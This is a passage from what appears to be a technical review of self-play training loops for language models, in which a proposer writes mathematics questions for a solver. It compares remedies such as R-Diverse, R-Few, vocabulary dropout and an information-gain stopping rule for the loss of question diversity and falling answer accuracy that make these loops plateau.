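One likely cause is that the questions lose their diversity. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Diverse* that R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only questions in the same batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier batches without losing any reward. The penalty also compares only wording, so it can miss the similarity between two problems that share few words but need the same pair of equations, such as one that asks how many chickens and rabbits are in a yard and another that asks how many cars there are among some vehicles, given the number of wheels.

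Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones. In R-Zero, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84% over the run. R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell during the run, which indicated that the questions were becoming more varied.

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that nearly all of the proposer's narrowing happened between the first and second iterations. The solver's average agreement with itself on new questions apparently rose over that interval from 0.50 to 0.86 with 4-billion-parameter models and from 0.71 to 0.92 with 8-billion-parameter ones. The loop keeps only questions on which this agreement is between 0.3 and 0.7. The Vendi score levelled off just as early, but measures of repeated wording hardly changed.

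Different measures may explain why this seems to contradict the R-Few curves, in which R-Zero's questions got harder. Yu and colleagues compared an untrained model's answers with answers from an outside source, while Dineen and colleagues measured how much the current solver's answers to the same question matched each other. A solver that learns from its own most common answers can end up giving the same wrong answer every time.

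Wrong answers were a serious problem in their runs. The proposer's stated answers were correct 56–81% of the time in the first iteration and 32–39% in the last. At the end of the 8-billion-parameter run, only 163 of about 8,000 generated questions had both suitable difficulty and a correct answer. The solver's final score across six tests was 39.4%, barely above the untrained model's 38.9%.

Wang and colleagues measured the problem from a different angle, by asking how much each round's text adds to the last. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from one round, then compare its average prediction error on the next round with its error on the first. Let P be the distribution of the old text and Q that of the new. If the small model fits P exactly, its error on the old text is the entropy H(P), and its error on the new text is H(Q) + KL(Q‖P), where KL measures how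 far Q departs from P. The difference, which they call the learnable information gain, is therefore

C = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P).

In the 15-round run, C reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. C can be zero even when the questions change, because they could move to new material and become more repetitive by the same amount. Fresh nonsense would also score well, so a high value doesn't mean that the text is useful. Still, C gave an early warning in all six methods the team followed, falling below a set threshold between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked.

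### Can a better algorithm replace the human examples?

R-Diverse changes what counts as a repeated question by comparing solutions. A separate code model turns each question into a Python solution with neutral variable names, and another model converts that program into numbers for comparison. The loop penalises questions whose solutions resemble others in the same batch or those stored from earlier rounds. It also mixes some old questions into the solver's training to prevent forgetting.

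On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero's average over seven mathematics tests peaked at 49.1 in the third iteration and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, close to the base model's 42.6. R-Diverse reached 50.7 after three iterations and 52.6 after five, and was still rising when the run ended.

Five of those tests also appear in the R-Few results. For those five, the table shows each method's average lead, in points, over its own team's run of R-Zero.

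| Method | Human questions | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| R-Diverse | none | 2.3 | 2.3 |

By this rough comparison, R-Diverse helped about as much as 2,300 human questions, but on the larger model it helped less than 11,600 did. The two teams scored some of the tests differently, and R-Diverse uses two outside models trained on human code. Even so, the result suggests that human examples help R-Few partly by keeping the proposer from repeating itself, and that an algorithm can do some of this instead.

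Vocabulary dropout is a much simpler remedy. For each batch, it blocks a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary, apart from a few tokens needed for formatting, so the proposer can't settle on fixed phrases. With 8-billion-parameter models, blocking 25% raised the solver's average by 4.4 points, to 43.8%. With 4-billion-parameter models, blocking 15% raised the average by one point, and blocking 25% lowered it by nearly two.

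To check that better questions caused the gain, Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the 8-billion-parameter runs, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained new 4-billion-parameter models on them. The model trained on dropout questions scored 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on ordinary R-Zero questions. So more varied questions helped even when the answers were correct. Dropout kept the questions more varied, but the proposer's answers still became less accurate over time.

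A stronger proposer didn't solve the problem either. A 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 38.8% when an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote its questions without dropout, compared with 38.3% when both models had 4 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues use their measure mainly to decide when to stop the loop. Their method, ATRI, also gives more weight to questions and answers that differ from the previous round, but the stopping rule accounted for most of the improvement over the same loop without either feature. A stopping rule can preserve the best model, but it doesn't raise performance past the plateau. When the researchers continued training on selected problems from outside the loop, the mathematics average rose by another 2.1 points. The model could still learn, but apparently not much from problems it wrote itself.

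How far each remedy delays the plateau is hard to judge, because most of the runs were short.

| Run | Length | Course of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| SeRL | 3 iterations | still rising on MATH-500 |
| R-Few | 100 solver steps, 50 proposer steps | plateau later than R-Zero's |
| R-Diverse | 5 iterations (75 solver steps, 25 proposer steps) | still rising |
| Vocabulary dropout | 5 iterations | higher final score with 8-billion models, mixed with 4-billion |
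| Six methods compared by Wang and colleagues | 15 rounds | all rose, levelled off and fell |

R-Diverse rose steadily over five iterations, but it was also one of the baselines in the 15-round comparison, so it probably peaks later rather than avoiding the decline. Absolute Zero, which uses Python to compute its answers, was another baseline, so wrong answers can't be the only reason these loops decline.

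The same comparison gives some reason for caution about human examples. STaR, which normally works from human questions with known answers, also improved and then declined. Yu and colleagues say R-Few delays the plateau but does not remove it. Like a proposer, a fixed sample of human questions can run out of useful problems, though this may take longer, as it did with ProRL's much larger set.

Human questions in R-Few also come with human answers, so its advantage over R-Zero could come as much from better marking as from better problems. A more decisive experiment would run R-Few and R-Diverse for at least 15 rounds, separately and combined, with an outside check on every answer. It would also train a model on R-Few's human questions alone for the same number of steps. If R-Diverse performed as well as R-Few throughout, human examples would seem replaceable in this kind of loop. It would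 be hard to justify using the loop at all if the model trained only on human questions matched both.
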